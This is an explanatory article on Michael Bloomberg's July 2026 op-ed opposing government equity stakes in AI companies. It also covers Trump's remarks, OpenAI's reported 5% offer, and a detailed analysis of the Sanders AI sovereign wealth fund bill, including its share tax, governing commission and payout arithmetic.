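# Michael Bloomberg's July 2026 op-ed against government ownership of AI companies

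## What Bloomberg wrote

On 20 July 2026 Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the financial data and media company Bloomberg LP and a former mayor of New York, published a column opposing any plan to give the US government shares in the largest artificial intelligence companies. It ran in Bloomberg Opinion, the commentary section of a news organisation he owns. The idea had support from people who rarely agree. President Donald Trump had told reporters on 5 June that a partnership with the companies "would be a beautiful thing", as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had reportedly offered the government about 5% of its shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had proposed a bill that would place half the shares of large AI companies in a public fund.

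Bloomberg, who is 84, owns about 88% of Bloomberg LP, a private company that sells data terminals to banks and traders and runs Bloomberg News. He started the business in 1981 after new management at his previous employer, the investment bank Salomon Brothers, fired him and paid him $10 million for his equity. He was mayor of New York City for three terms, from 2002 to 2013, and has given away more than $21 billion, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Michael R. Bloomberg*. He entered the race for the Democratic presidential nomination in November 2019, spent about $935 million of his own money, won 61 delegates and withdrew the following March.

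During that race, he debated Sanders in Las Vegas on 19 February 2020, and the two argued about an issue close to the subject of the column. According to the Euronews (2020) transcript, a moderator raised Sanders's plan to make large companies turn over up to 20% of their ownership to their employees. Sanders defended it by telling Bloomberg that his workers might have played some part in making his fortune. Asked whether he supported the plan as the owner of a large company, Bloomberg answered "Absolutely not" and added, "We're not going to throw out capitalism." He said that other countries had tried that under the name of communism and that it had failed. Part of the audience booed, and Sanders, who calls himself a democratic socialist, called the remark "a cheap shot". That plan would have given the shares to workers, while the Sanders bill of 2026 would give them to a public fund, but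 both require companies to give up part of their ownership. Bloomberg's preferred remedy has not changed much either. Later in the same exchange, he rejected a wealth tax but said that the rich should pay more.

On Bloomberg's own website, the column is headlined *Government-Owned AI Is a Terrible Idea*. The original headline probably used "dangerous" instead of "terrible", judging by the address of the Bloomberg Opinion page, which Colliander linked to in *Miljardären Bloomberg varnar för Trumps AI-planer* (2026), a report for the Swedish business site Realtid. Both adjectives appear in the column's first two paragraphs, so the difference matters little. The Daily Item, a newspaper in Lynn, Massachusetts, reprinted the whole column on 22 July, and the first three paragraphs of the reprint match the version on Bloomberg's site word for word.

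### Shares, votes and dilution

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its holder gains if the price rises, may receive dividends (profits that the company pays out) and often has a vote on who sits on the board and on major decisions such as a sale. An equity stake is a holding of shares. *Stocks*, a guide on the US government's Investor.gov site, distinguishes common stock, which comes with votes, from preferred stock, whose holders usually have no vote but receive their dividends first and are ahead of common stockholders if the company goes bankrupt. Founders and managers often keep a class of shares with extra votes, so a group that owns less than half of a company's shares can control the outcome of a shareholder vote, as FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, explains in its own *Stocks*. You therefore can't tell much about a shareholder's power from the
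 percentage alone. A government with 5% of a company in non-voting shares would have a claim on its value but no formal say in how it is run.

The usual way to bring in a new owner is to issue new shares, which dilutes the existing owners because each share they hold becomes a smaller fraction of the company. BDC's *Equity dilution*, an explainer from Canada's state development bank, gives the example of a company with 100,000 shares and 100 holders who own 1% each. If the company issues 10,000 new shares to ten newcomers, each original holder's stake falls to about 0.9%, with slightly less voting power. If annual earnings stay at $17,000, earnings per share drop from 17 cents to 15.5. Giving a newcomer 5% of the original company would take about 5,263 new shares, and giving it half would take 100,000, halving everyone else's percentage. In an ordinary share issue the newcomer pays, and the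 company can make up the loss by using the money to grow, but it receives no money if the shares are a gift or a tax. A government that receives shares may put them in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that holds assets for the public and may pay out part of their value. *What is a Sovereign Wealth Fund?*, from the funds' own association, IFSWF, uses a stricter definition that requires state ownership, financial objectives and some investment in foreign assets. A fund holding only American AI shares would not meet the last requirement, though politicians use the term more loosely.

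### The argument

The column is under a thousand words. Bloomberg first argues that the case for public ownership rests on a mistake, then spends the rest of the column on the damage he expects public ownership to do. He makes eight main claims.

1. The public already benefits from AI. Trump had said that ownership would let Americans share in the technology's success, and Bloomberg replies that they share in it now. His examples are people using chatbots, banks catching fraud, doctors fighting disease, small businesses doing their bookkeeping and marketing, farmers raising yields, and pension funds managing their portfolios. He expects the gains to widen as productivity and growth rise and as new AI companies lead people to found other companies, with jobs in them. When the AI companies go public, meaning that they list their shares on a stock exchange, he thinks their profits will spread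 further still.

2. If the companies pay too little, the remedy is the tax code. Growth should bring governments more revenue, which Bloomberg would like to see go into education, job training and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI. He allows that the AI companies might not be contributing enough. In that case Congress should change the tax rules and leave ownership alone. He does not say which taxes he would change, or by how much.

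3. A government shareholder corrupts competition and regulation. This is the centre of the column. Once the state owns part of a private company, Bloomberg writes, politics comes before profit, favouritism and cronyism take root (cronyism being favours that officials do for companies because of their connections and not their merit), innovation and competitiveness suffer, and "regulation is corrupted". He describes two ways in which this happens. Companies begin to win through political connections, lobbying budgets and electoral calculation, where before they had to make the better product. They also grow timid: the more taxpayers' money is at stake, the stronger the pull towards decisions that are politically safe and away from risks that might pay off handsomely.

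4. Large firms gain at the expense of small ones. To Bloomberg the OpenAI offer is "a red flag", because the biggest firms, with their lawyers and lobbyists, are already too likely to shape the rules in their own favour. A government that was part owner as well as regulator would make it easier for them to shut out startups. He expects this to hurt innovation and consumer choice, lower wages and raise prices. He leaves one step for the reader to supply, presumably that a government loses money on its shares when a newcomer takes customers from the company it part-owns.

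5. The public will pay for bailouts. Bloomberg gives this a single sentence, in which the companies become "too big and bloated to fail" and taxpayers have to rescue them. The phrase adapts "too big to fail", the label for a company whose collapse would do so much harm that the government feels bound to save it. He writes of when this happens, not if.

6. The stakes that the government already holds are misguided. Washington is part owner of a variety of technology companies, and Bloomberg lists the reasons that officials have given: securing supply chains, protecting national security, getting a "piece of the action". He rejects all of these agreements without naming a single company, and holds up the defence industry, which he calls inefficient, as a warning of what happens when government and business get too close. American AI companies lead the world, in his account, because they could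 experiment and fail without undue interference from the state.

7. Ownership threatens free speech. AI companies are often speech platforms, Bloomberg argues, since people get information from what their systems produce. Censorship and surveillance worry him, but he dwells longest on the chance that politics will "infect AI output" and that a government will end up distorting information and knowledge at the source. He asks readers to set aside what they think of the current administration. The potential for propaganda, he writes, would make George Orwell blush (Orwell wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the novel about a state that rewrites facts), and the danger grows as AI becomes more capable.

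8. Both parties should reject the idea. Bloomberg thinks that Democrats and Republicans alike see quick money and that neither is looking further ahead. The White House, he warns, is considering enormous new powers for the government over companies that may shape science, education and warfare, at a cost to freedom and democracy as well as to the economy. Karl Marx, who is smiling in the first paragraph, returns in the last to approve.

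Bloomberg's claims vary in strength more than his tone does. He writes that competition "can break down" when the government buys in, but a paragraph later that the effects "will corrupt regulatory decisions", and that AI's downsides "will be infinitely greater" under part public ownership. The column's only numbers are the sizes of the two stakes, 50% in the Sanders bill and 5% in the OpenAI offer, and Bloomberg treats both as versions of one bad idea. He doesn't mention voting rights or say whether he would object as much to a small holding of non-voting shares as to half of a company with seats on its board. Several of his claims look much stronger against the larger stake.

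### How the press reported it

Fortune covered the column on 21 July, in Roytburg's *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan* (2026). Colliander's piece for Realtid followed a day later and seems to draw on Roytburg's, since both give the same three examples of AI's uses in the same order, including "medical research", where Bloomberg had written of doctors fighting diseases. Both reporters correctly outline his argument that the public already benefits and that any shortfall should be fixed through the tax code, but they get some details wrong.

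Bloomberg uses "smoke-filled backroom" to describe what the market becomes after the government takes shares in AI companies. He is mostly complimentary about the present market, though he complains that the biggest firms have too much influence over the rules. Roytburg describes the backroom correctly in the last paragraph of the Fortune article, where the market "will transform into" one. In the Swedish report, Colliander first mistakenly applies the image to the emerging market and adds deals behind closed doors, which the column doesn't mention, but later gives the correct version too.

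A more serious error is the claim that Bloomberg was writing about a planned economy. Roytburg writes that Bloomberg's line about Marx referred to "the centrally planned economy on offer". In the Swedish version, Colliander reports that Bloomberg himself believes a centrally run economy is under consideration, and links to the column as support. The column contains no such phrase. Central planning means that the state decides what companies produce and at what price. Bloomberg is writing about something much narrower, a government that owns part of some companies and lets politics influence their decisions.

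Both reporters also describe Bloomberg as worried that a profit motive would compromise the regulator. Roytburg writes that Washington would turn from a regulator into "an investor with incentives for profit". Bloomberg does accuse both parties of seeing dollar signs, but the first harm he lists is that politics will override profit, which is nearly the opposite complaint. He also expects the government to keep regulating while it owns shares, and he objects to it doing both.

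The coverage gives corruption more weight than Bloomberg's op-ed does. Roytburg writes that Bloomberg "ultimately" predicted it, and Colliander calls it the result of the whole scheme. Bloomberg never uses the noun. He ends one list of harms by saying that regulation is corrupted and starts another by saying that regulatory decisions will be corrupted, but he doesn't rank the items in either list. He means that regulators will bend their judgement to suit companies in which the state has money. That is broader than bribery, which many readers will take "corruption" to mean.

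Roytburg and Colliander make a smaller change to Bloomberg's point about the stock market. Bloomberg says only that profits will spread more widely as AI companies go public. Roytburg has him arguing that Americans "could just buy shares", and Colliander has him arguing that anyone could. That is a fair guess at what he meant, but his wording also covers people who own shares only through a pension fund. Neither reporter mentions his claims about startups and bailouts or his rejection of the stakes that the government already holds, and both reduce his argument about speech to the joke about Orwell.

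Fortune also overstated how alone Bloomberg was. Roytburg writes that with the populist left, the populist right and the AI companies in favour, "one person isn't cheering". But others had objected weeks before. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, came out against government stakes on 5 June, as Ma reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (2026), also for Fortune. Five days later the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called the proposal a bad idea emerging on both left and right. The economist Allison Schrager made a free-market case against it in *AI Might Be a Great Investment, But Not for the Government*, which criticised Sanders and Vice President JD Vance. Bloomberg is more careful than Fortune, writing that Democrats and Republicans have offered "little criticism" of colleagues in their own party, which allows for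 exceptions such as Sacks.

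## What Trump said and what OpenAI offered

When Bloomberg wrote his column, "Trump's plan" consisted of some remarks by the president and an offer that OpenAI had reportedly made in private talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested government ownership directly to Trump in early 2025, before those remarks, and occasionally raised it with senior officials afterward. The Washington news site NOTUS made these conversations public in early June 2026 in *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which relied on three people familiar with the talks.

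### Altman's pitch and the public wealth fund

A source told Bloomberg News that Altman's early version already had AI companies donating shares to start a fund, in a story that the Miami Herald also ran as *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. Mueller (2026), in Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, adds that Altman pictured a hybrid of the Alaska Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts. Alaska's fund invests part of the state's oil revenue as a single pool and pays residents a yearly dividend. A Trump Account is an investment account that belongs to an individual child and that the federal government seeds at birth.

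OpenAI publicly proposed a version of the idea in April 2026, when it included a public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy proposals it called "intentionally early and exploratory". In the passage that NOTUS quotes, OpenAI recommended giving every citizen, including people with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The fund would hold a diversified mix of long-term assets in both AI companies and the much larger group of firms that use AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* makes the case for such a fund by arguing that as machines take over work that people used to earn a living from, wealth goes to whoever owns the machines, so more people should be owners.

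OpenAI did not say where the fund's first assets would come from. It left that for policymakers and AI companies to work out together, which could mean a tax, public borrowing or a gift of shares. The published paper is vaguer on this point than what Altman had reportedly suggested in private a year earlier, and it describes a different investment. The value of a fund that held only donated AI shares would depend on a handful of companies. Its managers would have to sell many of those shares and buy other assets to create the diversified fund described in the paper.

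### Trump's remarks in June

The talks NOTUS described were about companies giving up shares voluntarily. One of its sources said the returns could pay for a dividend to every American household. But the details were still changing, and several people involved warned there might never be a deal. The White House declined to comment, and OpenAI's spokeswoman referred NOTUS to the April paper.

Trump discussed government stakes in AI companies with reporters aboard Air Force One on 5 June. His remarks, transcribed in full in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One, 6.5.26* (2026), were much less definite than the headlines they produced. When a reporter first asked whether he was considering such stakes, Trump praised his deal with the chipmaker Intel, in which the government had taken a stake the year before, and the conversation moved on to basketball.

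Some minutes later another reporter asked Trump whether he had spoken to Altman. Trump described "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies. He said he had spoken with all of them, and that the big ones would probably all come to the White House the following week. He said they were discussing how "the American people can benefit from the success of AI". Bloomberg's first argument answers this claim. Trump immediately gave a second reason, that people are "going to like it better" if they have a share in it. So at least part of the purpose was to make an unpopular industry more popular, which Bloomberg's reply doesn't address. Trump added that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way.

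Trump's most quoted words on the plan, "a beautiful thing", came in his answer to a question about whether Americans would receive dividends. "We'll see," he said. He then compared the idea to making the public a partner in a revolution, which he said would be beautiful and "would make them rich". He gave no percentage for the AI companies and did not mention a fund or votes. When a reporter brought up Sanders's proposal for 50%, Trump neither accepted nor rejected the figure. He said he had been talking about the idea for the past year.

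Some of the companies were surprised. Four people familiar with the matter told the Washington Examiner that certain AI firms had taken no part in the conversations Trump described (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 9 June 2026). Nobody had scheduled the White House meeting either. One source guessed that Trump had talked to one person and then exaggerated, and several believed that the person was Altman. An anonymous industry source, who may well work for a competitor, suggested that OpenAI wanted government support so that it wouldn't "go belly up". A former Trump aide saw the episode as an opening move by a president who often announces things to make them happen.

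Trump repeated the announcement the next day. Reuters' *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (2026) quotes him as saying he would meet "the top 12 or 15 executives very shortly" to discuss giving something back to the public, which would then become "very rich". He thought the companies would agree. A week later, according to Mueller, there had still been no meeting or decision. Executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly, and an industry lobbyist doubted that any AI company would make a real effort, even those that had spoken favorably of the idea.

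Trump's cabinet hadn't agreed on what to do with the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Altman's hybrid combined the two. The choice matters for Bloomberg's argument because a fund would leave government appointees in control of one large block of shares. Individual accounts could spread ownership across millions of people, although someone would still have to decide who casts the shareholder votes.

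### The 5% offer

On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Supporters of the idea in the industry had previously talked about 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump*, published the day after the Air Force One remarks. The Financial Times described the offer as an attempt to "clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in from the Trump administration", in a passage that the German blog Neunetz quotes in *FT* (2026). OpenAI said a government stake would let the public share in the gains from AI, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A source told Axios that the conversations were "very preliminary".

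The government would pay nothing. It would hold the shares through a new public wealth vehicle, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). That is consistent with the fund in the April paper. The proposal also involved other American AI companies handing over similar stakes, and the Financial Times could not establish whether they were willing. If they refused, OpenAI could still give away its own 5%, but the public would own part of only one AI company, and the government would have a financial reason to favor that company over its rivals.

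On the same day, Kernen asked Trump whether the report was true, whether such a stake was possible and whether he would like other AI companies to do the same, according to the text of the interview that Senate Democrats published as *Joe Kernen Interviews President Trump for CNBC* (2026). Trump talked about Intel again at some length and answered none of the three questions before Kernen moved on to Chinese AI.

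### Anthropic's position

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, stayed out of the talks. A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS in early June that the company was not discussing equity with the administration, and the Washington Examiner was told the same a few days later. After the Financial Times report, a source told Reuters that the White House and Anthropic had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). These accounts are hard to reconcile with Trump's claim to have spoken with all the companies, unless he and Anthropic had talked about something else.

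The administration placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models in mid-June and lifted them around the start of July. Mueller speculated that this kind of pressure could become a step towards government stakes if Trump chose to insist on them. None of the reporting shows that officials asked Anthropic for shares in return for lifting the controls.

Anthropic had published ideas close to the plan, but the press sometimes overstated its commitment to them. The Bloomberg News story of 5 June referred to earlier calls by both OpenAI and Anthropic for government-run wealth funds. But Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) lists sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI as one of nine categories of ideas collected from outside experts and others. Anthropic grouped them with responses to fast-moving scenarios, which might involve dramatic job losses, and warned that the proposals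 did not necessarily represent its own positions.

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework of June 2026 recommended extending the new accounts for children to all Americans and funding them in more ways, "including with equity in AI companies" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic wanted this to begin while unemployment is still about 5%, because the accounts need years to grow. It mentioned AI sovereign wealth funds only for a scenario in which unemployment exceeds any historical peak, and said it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that scenario. So Anthropic supports letting individuals own AI shares and treats a state fund as something to study. It didn't say how the accounts would obtain the shares, or whether it would contribute any of its own.

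### The TIME interview

Trump returned to the subject on 28 September, in a White House interview with Eric Cortellessa and Sam Jacobs of TIME. He had eaten dinner with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the night before, and spoke warmly of him. Trump also warned that regulation can put companies out of business. TIME (2026) published the transcript on 1 October.

The interviewers asked Trump whether he would nationalise the leading AI companies, and he said no. They then asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had with Intel. "I might. Maybe I could do that," he replied (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He then talked about Intel again and the cut the government takes from some of Nvidia's chip sales.

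This was weaker than what he had said in June, when he expected the companies to agree and promised a meeting within days. Nearly four months after the Air Force One remarks, he was still describing a government stake as a possibility. He rejected nationalisation, which would give the state control of the companies, but left open a smaller holding, which opponents of the plan often conflate with nationalisation.

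### What remained unspecified

Trump never said how large a stake he wanted. The 5% figure reportedly came from OpenAI, and no official publicly adopted it in these statements. Neither Trump nor OpenAI said whether the shares would carry voting rights. In *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, Deutscher (2026) also raised the possibility of a "golden share" like the one the government holds in U.S. Steel. A golden share lets its owner veto certain decisions however little of the company it owns. It was unclear whether officials would ask AI companies for one.

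Who would hold the shares was also undecided. Bessent and Lutnick disagreed, and a sovereign wealth fund would have needed a lot of work because the administration had dropped its general plan for one in 2025 amid concerns about the national debt.

It was equally unclear how any money would reach citizens. People usually imagine a dividend, which a company pays out of its profits, but OpenAI's internal projections showed losses of $14 billion for 2026 and $44 billion in total between 2023 and 2029, according to figures Lichtenberg takes from The Information, a technology news site. Even profitable technology companies often reinvest what they earn. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that he expected no dividends in the normal sense "for a very long time", and asked what a share in such a company would even mean. The shares may rise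 in value, but the fund would have to sell some of them or borrow against them to give citizens cash.

Finally, nobody had identified a legal route for companies to hand equity to the government. People who spoke to NOTUS said the mechanism was unclear and might be an obstacle. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found the same gap in both Trump's idea and Sanders's. According to Deutscher, a gift on OpenAI's terms might need an act of Congress. Copying the Intel deal, in which the company received government grants in exchange for shares, would be expensive at AI companies' current valuations. A tax payable in shares would certainly need Congress's approval, and Republicans there had been sceptical of Sanders's proposal. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told Mueller that even the milder idea of companies ceding shares to the administration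 was a "head-scratcher".

### What 5% would be worth

If the government received 5% of OpenAI and sold it at the $850 billion valuation reported in June, it would raise $42.5 billion, or $125 for each of 340 million Americans. That valuation is rounded from the $852 billion that investors agreed to in March, the latest figure in the reporting on the offer. The table below includes the $1 trillion valuation that OpenAI reportedly hoped to reach when it listed its shares, and Anthropic's valuation in early July, both from Deutscher's report.

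| Company and valuation | Value of 5% | Per American, once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $125 |
| OpenAI, $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 |
| OpenAI, $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 |
| Anthropic, $965 billion | $48.25 billion | $142 |

At company valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion, stakes in both would come to about $267 a person. Taxes and costs would reduce these payments, as would any fall in the share price caused by the government selling tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares. The payments would also be made only once, and the public would then own no shares. If a fund instead kept its OpenAI shares and sold a few each year to pay out 4% of their value, each American would get about $5 a year at the March valuation.

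Nobody would get rich from that, although Trump had promised they would. He could keep that promise only if the companies grew, more companies joined, or the government took a much larger stake. To pay every American $1,000 once, the government would need 5% of companies worth $6.8 trillion in total, nearly four times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic in early July. Adding Google and Meta would bring the total much closer to that figure, but executives at some companies, including Meta, had already reacted coldly.

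## What the Sanders bill would do

The bill that Bernie Sanders published on 18 June 2026 would take a stake in each company ten times as large as the one in the OpenAI offer, and it would cover far more companies. Sanders had announced it on 1 June in a Senate speech, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would create an excise tax (a tax on a particular product or activity) that companies would pay in shares. The government would pay nothing for the shares. According to the People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank that supports the plan, many critics missed this and attacked Sanders for wanting to spend public money on AI stocks.

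### Which companies it reaches

A company owes the tax if its AI businesses take in more than $200 million in a year. The test is sales and not profit, so a company losing billions would still owe it. Companies under common ownership count as one, which stops a group from escaping by dividing its sales among subsidiaries. Four kinds of business count:

- AI data centres. A site qualifies if companies use it to develop or run AI models at scale. It also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI computing.
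- AI computing hardware. This means chips, but also the computers, networking equipment and storage systems that will go into an AI data centre.
- AI services, meaning the development, distribution or sale of a model whose training took at least 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The Treasury would adjust the figure every year as training methods improve.
- Advanced robotics, meaning machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial work at least partly independently of a human operator.

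The bill defines the companies it would tax broadly. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) counted Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among those affected, and a maker of warehouse robots could easily qualify too. The People's Policy Project assumed a much narrower scope, with the tax falling on OpenAI, Anthropic and a new company split off from Google to own its Gemini models.

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion. Since the fund would own half of each company, the AI businesses must be worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth about $1.8 trillion in early July, or 13% of that, so most of the fund's value has to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and other technology giants. Sanders's office gave no breakdown in its press release or its summary of the bill.

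### Splitting off the AI business

Sanders wants the public to own half of Amazon's computing business but none of its grocery business. The bill would therefore require the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, to make each company separate its AI business from everything else within 90 days. The separated company could not run or finance any other kind of business, share directors or officers with a non-AI company, or enter a joint venture with one. No company with other business could own it. Google, for example, would have to sell its Gemini business or give the shares to its own shareholders, because moving Gemini into a subsidiary would not be enough. Google's search engine would then be a customer of a company half owned by the government.

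Ninety days is very little time to break up a company of that size. Axios also doubted that anyone could draw the line between AI and non-AI business, comparing it to the line between online and offline business in 1998, which soon became meaningless. The tax falls due at the deadline even if the split is unfinished. But the bill imposes it on "the separated entity", so it is unclear what the government would own half of if that entity did not exist yet.

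The rule does solve a problem that the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz had noticed. The bill grew out of their 2025 article, *Sharing the Algorithm*, which proposed a tax on AI companies payable in shares. In one of their designs, each company would put its AI into a new entity and give the public part of that entity. They warned that the parent company could then manipulate the entity's value, since there would be no other outside shareholders to object. The Sanders bill would require the parent to give up the AI business altogether.

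### The tax in shares

Each company would pay only in newly issued shares. To give the government a 50% stake, it would have to issue as many shares as it already has, so a company with 1 billion shares would issue another billion. A founder who owned 200 million shares would keep them all, but they would make up 10% of the company instead of 20%. If the company was worth $100 billion and its value didn't change, each share would fall from $100 to $50, and the founder's holding would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion.

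The same would happen to all other shareholders, including pension funds, and Axios asked whether the bill would take from the ordinary Americans it is supposed to help. Some of them would lose, but only if they owned a fairly large amount of the affected shares. Each of 340 million Americans would have a notional claim on about $20,600 of a $7 trillion fund. Someone who held $41,200 of the affected shares would break even, losing half, or $20,600. People with less would come out ahead on paper, and people with large retirement accounts might not. This comparison overstates the benefit, though, because people can sell the shares in their retirement accounts but could not sell a claim on the fund.

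The government must also receive each class of share in proportion, which matters where founders hold shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 900 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder holds 100 million shares with ten votes each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but has 52.6% of the votes. The tax would double the number of shares in each class, giving the government half the votes and leaving the founder with 26.3%. The company's charter could not prevent this, because the bill overrides any limit on issuing shares and any requirement that shareholders approve.

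Half the votes is enough to block anything that needs a majority, and enough to pass it with the support of one small shareholder. Bearer-Friend and Polcz had written that they did not envision a controlling interest for the public, so Sanders went well beyond the proposal he adapted. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told The Center Square, a news service, that "control will be maintained by the tech oligarchs". His claim is hard to reconcile with the public holding half the votes, unless he meant that executives would still run the companies day to day and would know far more about them than any commissioner.

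Sanders calls this a "one-time" tax, as does his office's summary, titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill also contains a second, permanent tax. Whenever a company issues more shares, it must issue the same number to the government. Suppose the company above, now with 2 billion shares, sells 100 million to investors. It must also give the government 100 million, so the founder's stake falls to 9.1% instead of 9.5%. Giving up two shares for every one sold is expensive for AI companies, which often cover their losses by selling shares. The rule also applies to shares that employees receive as pay, even if the company promised them before the bill became law.

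A company that paid too little would owe extra shares as a penalty, calculated as if the tax rate were 60%. The penalty was probably meant to leave the government with 60% of the company. Read literally, however, it is added to the original tax, so a company with 1 billion shares that handed over none would owe 2.5 billion and end up 71% government-owned. The bill would also treat many companies that moved abroad as American if the same shareholders still owned most of them, or if their managers stayed in the United States and they still did a good deal of business there. Large buyers of AI products would have to report their purchases to the tax authority so that it could check what the sellers declared.

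### Who would cast the votes

The shares would go into a fund at the Treasury, managed by a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four, including the chair, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. Five of the seats are for people with backgrounds in labour, the management of large funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could belong to the same party. Members would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

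Sanders's summary calls the lists bipartisan, which is an overstatement. The majority leader and the Speaker both come from the party that controls their chamber, and in 2026 both were Republicans. For the five specialist seats, they would have to consult the senior member of each party on a relevant committee but would not have to take the advice. The bill sets no deadline for producing the lists, so a leader who disliked the commission could leave seats empty.

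In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, an article defending the bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The resemblance is loose. The Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, which makes it hard for one president to replace them all, whereas the commissioners would serve much shorter terms that aren't staggered.

Under the bill's conflict-of-interest rules, commissioners, their spouses and their dependants could not own any part of an AI company covered by the tax, and commissioners would have to put any other shares in a blind trust. Anyone who had worked for one of the covered companies in the previous two years could not join the commission, and commissioners could not work for one in the five years after leaving. Every quarter, the commission would have to publish how it had voted at each company.

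It would also have to publish a yearly report on what "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company had done there. This looks like a drafting mistake, because another clause bars anyone who sits on such a board from being a commissioner. Read literally, the bill would require a report that covers nobody.

The commission would elect as many representatives to each company's board as its votes allowed. Directors normally have a legal duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders. These directors would instead pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it. Because solvency is the only financial goal, a representative could vote against a very profitable product to protect jobs, as long as the company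 could still pay its debts.

The bill forbids the commission from using its votes at competing companies to coordinate their conduct, or in a way that has that effect. *An End to AI Competition*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, questions how anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same goals. The difficulty is greatest where Sanders most wants the commission to act. If its representatives persuaded OpenAI to delay a dangerous model and then persuaded Anthropic to do the same, a court could well call that coordination. If the commission acted at only one company, the other would pull ahead.

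Bloomberg predicted that taxpayers would end up bailing out the companies. The bill bans using the fund's money to rescue any failing company, including an AI company. Congress could still rescue an AI company with other money, and might feel more pressure to do so if the public owned half of it.

### What would be paid out, and from what

According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the press release Sen. Bernie Sanders' office issued with the bill, everyone in America could receive more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

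Estimates of the fund's size vary widely because people count different companies. The People's Policy Project put the shares of the three companies it counted at over $1 trillion. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* (2026), published before the bill's text came out, valued half of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion.

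| Companies counted | Value of the fund | 5% a year | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini (People's Policy Project) | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 |
| Top seven AI companies (Washington Examiner) | $2.5 trillion | $125 billion | $368 |
| All companies covered (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |

The bill doesn't guarantee anyone a payment. It authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, but Congress would have to pass a law appropriating the money. It could spend all of it on direct payments or none. The other permitted uses, which are health care, education, housing and the environment, would draw on the same money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz overstate the requirement when they write that the fund would be "obligated to make public distributions".

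The source of the cash is also unclear. The fund would hold shares, and under the bill no payout "shall require the sale" of them. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends and admitted that many AI firms make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A company pays the same dividend on every share of a class, whoever owns it, so for the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year, half of it to private shareholders. If they paid dividends of 1% of their value, the fund would get $70 billion, or roughly $206 a person.

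There are other ways to raise cash, but each has drawbacks. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggested in their 2025 article that a public fund could borrow against its shares, which would leave it with debts if the shares fell. More recently they have suggested selling some shares regularly. Under the bill, a payout may not force a sale, but nothing expressly stops the commission from choosing to sell, although Roll Call and Axios both reported that the bill forbids sales. Every sale would reduce the public's votes, though, and Sanders wants the votes at least as much as the money. The commission's representatives could also press the companies for bigger dividends, but that could leave the companies with too little money to invest.

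Sanders told the Associated Press (2026) that the public is "not going to lose any money" if the AI bubble bursts. This is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But those shares would lose value like everyone else's, and a country that had come to rely on the fund's payments for health care or housing would be hurt by the loss. The bill itself might also lower share prices. Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told The Center Square that Sanders was probably relying on market valuations that the tax would reduce.

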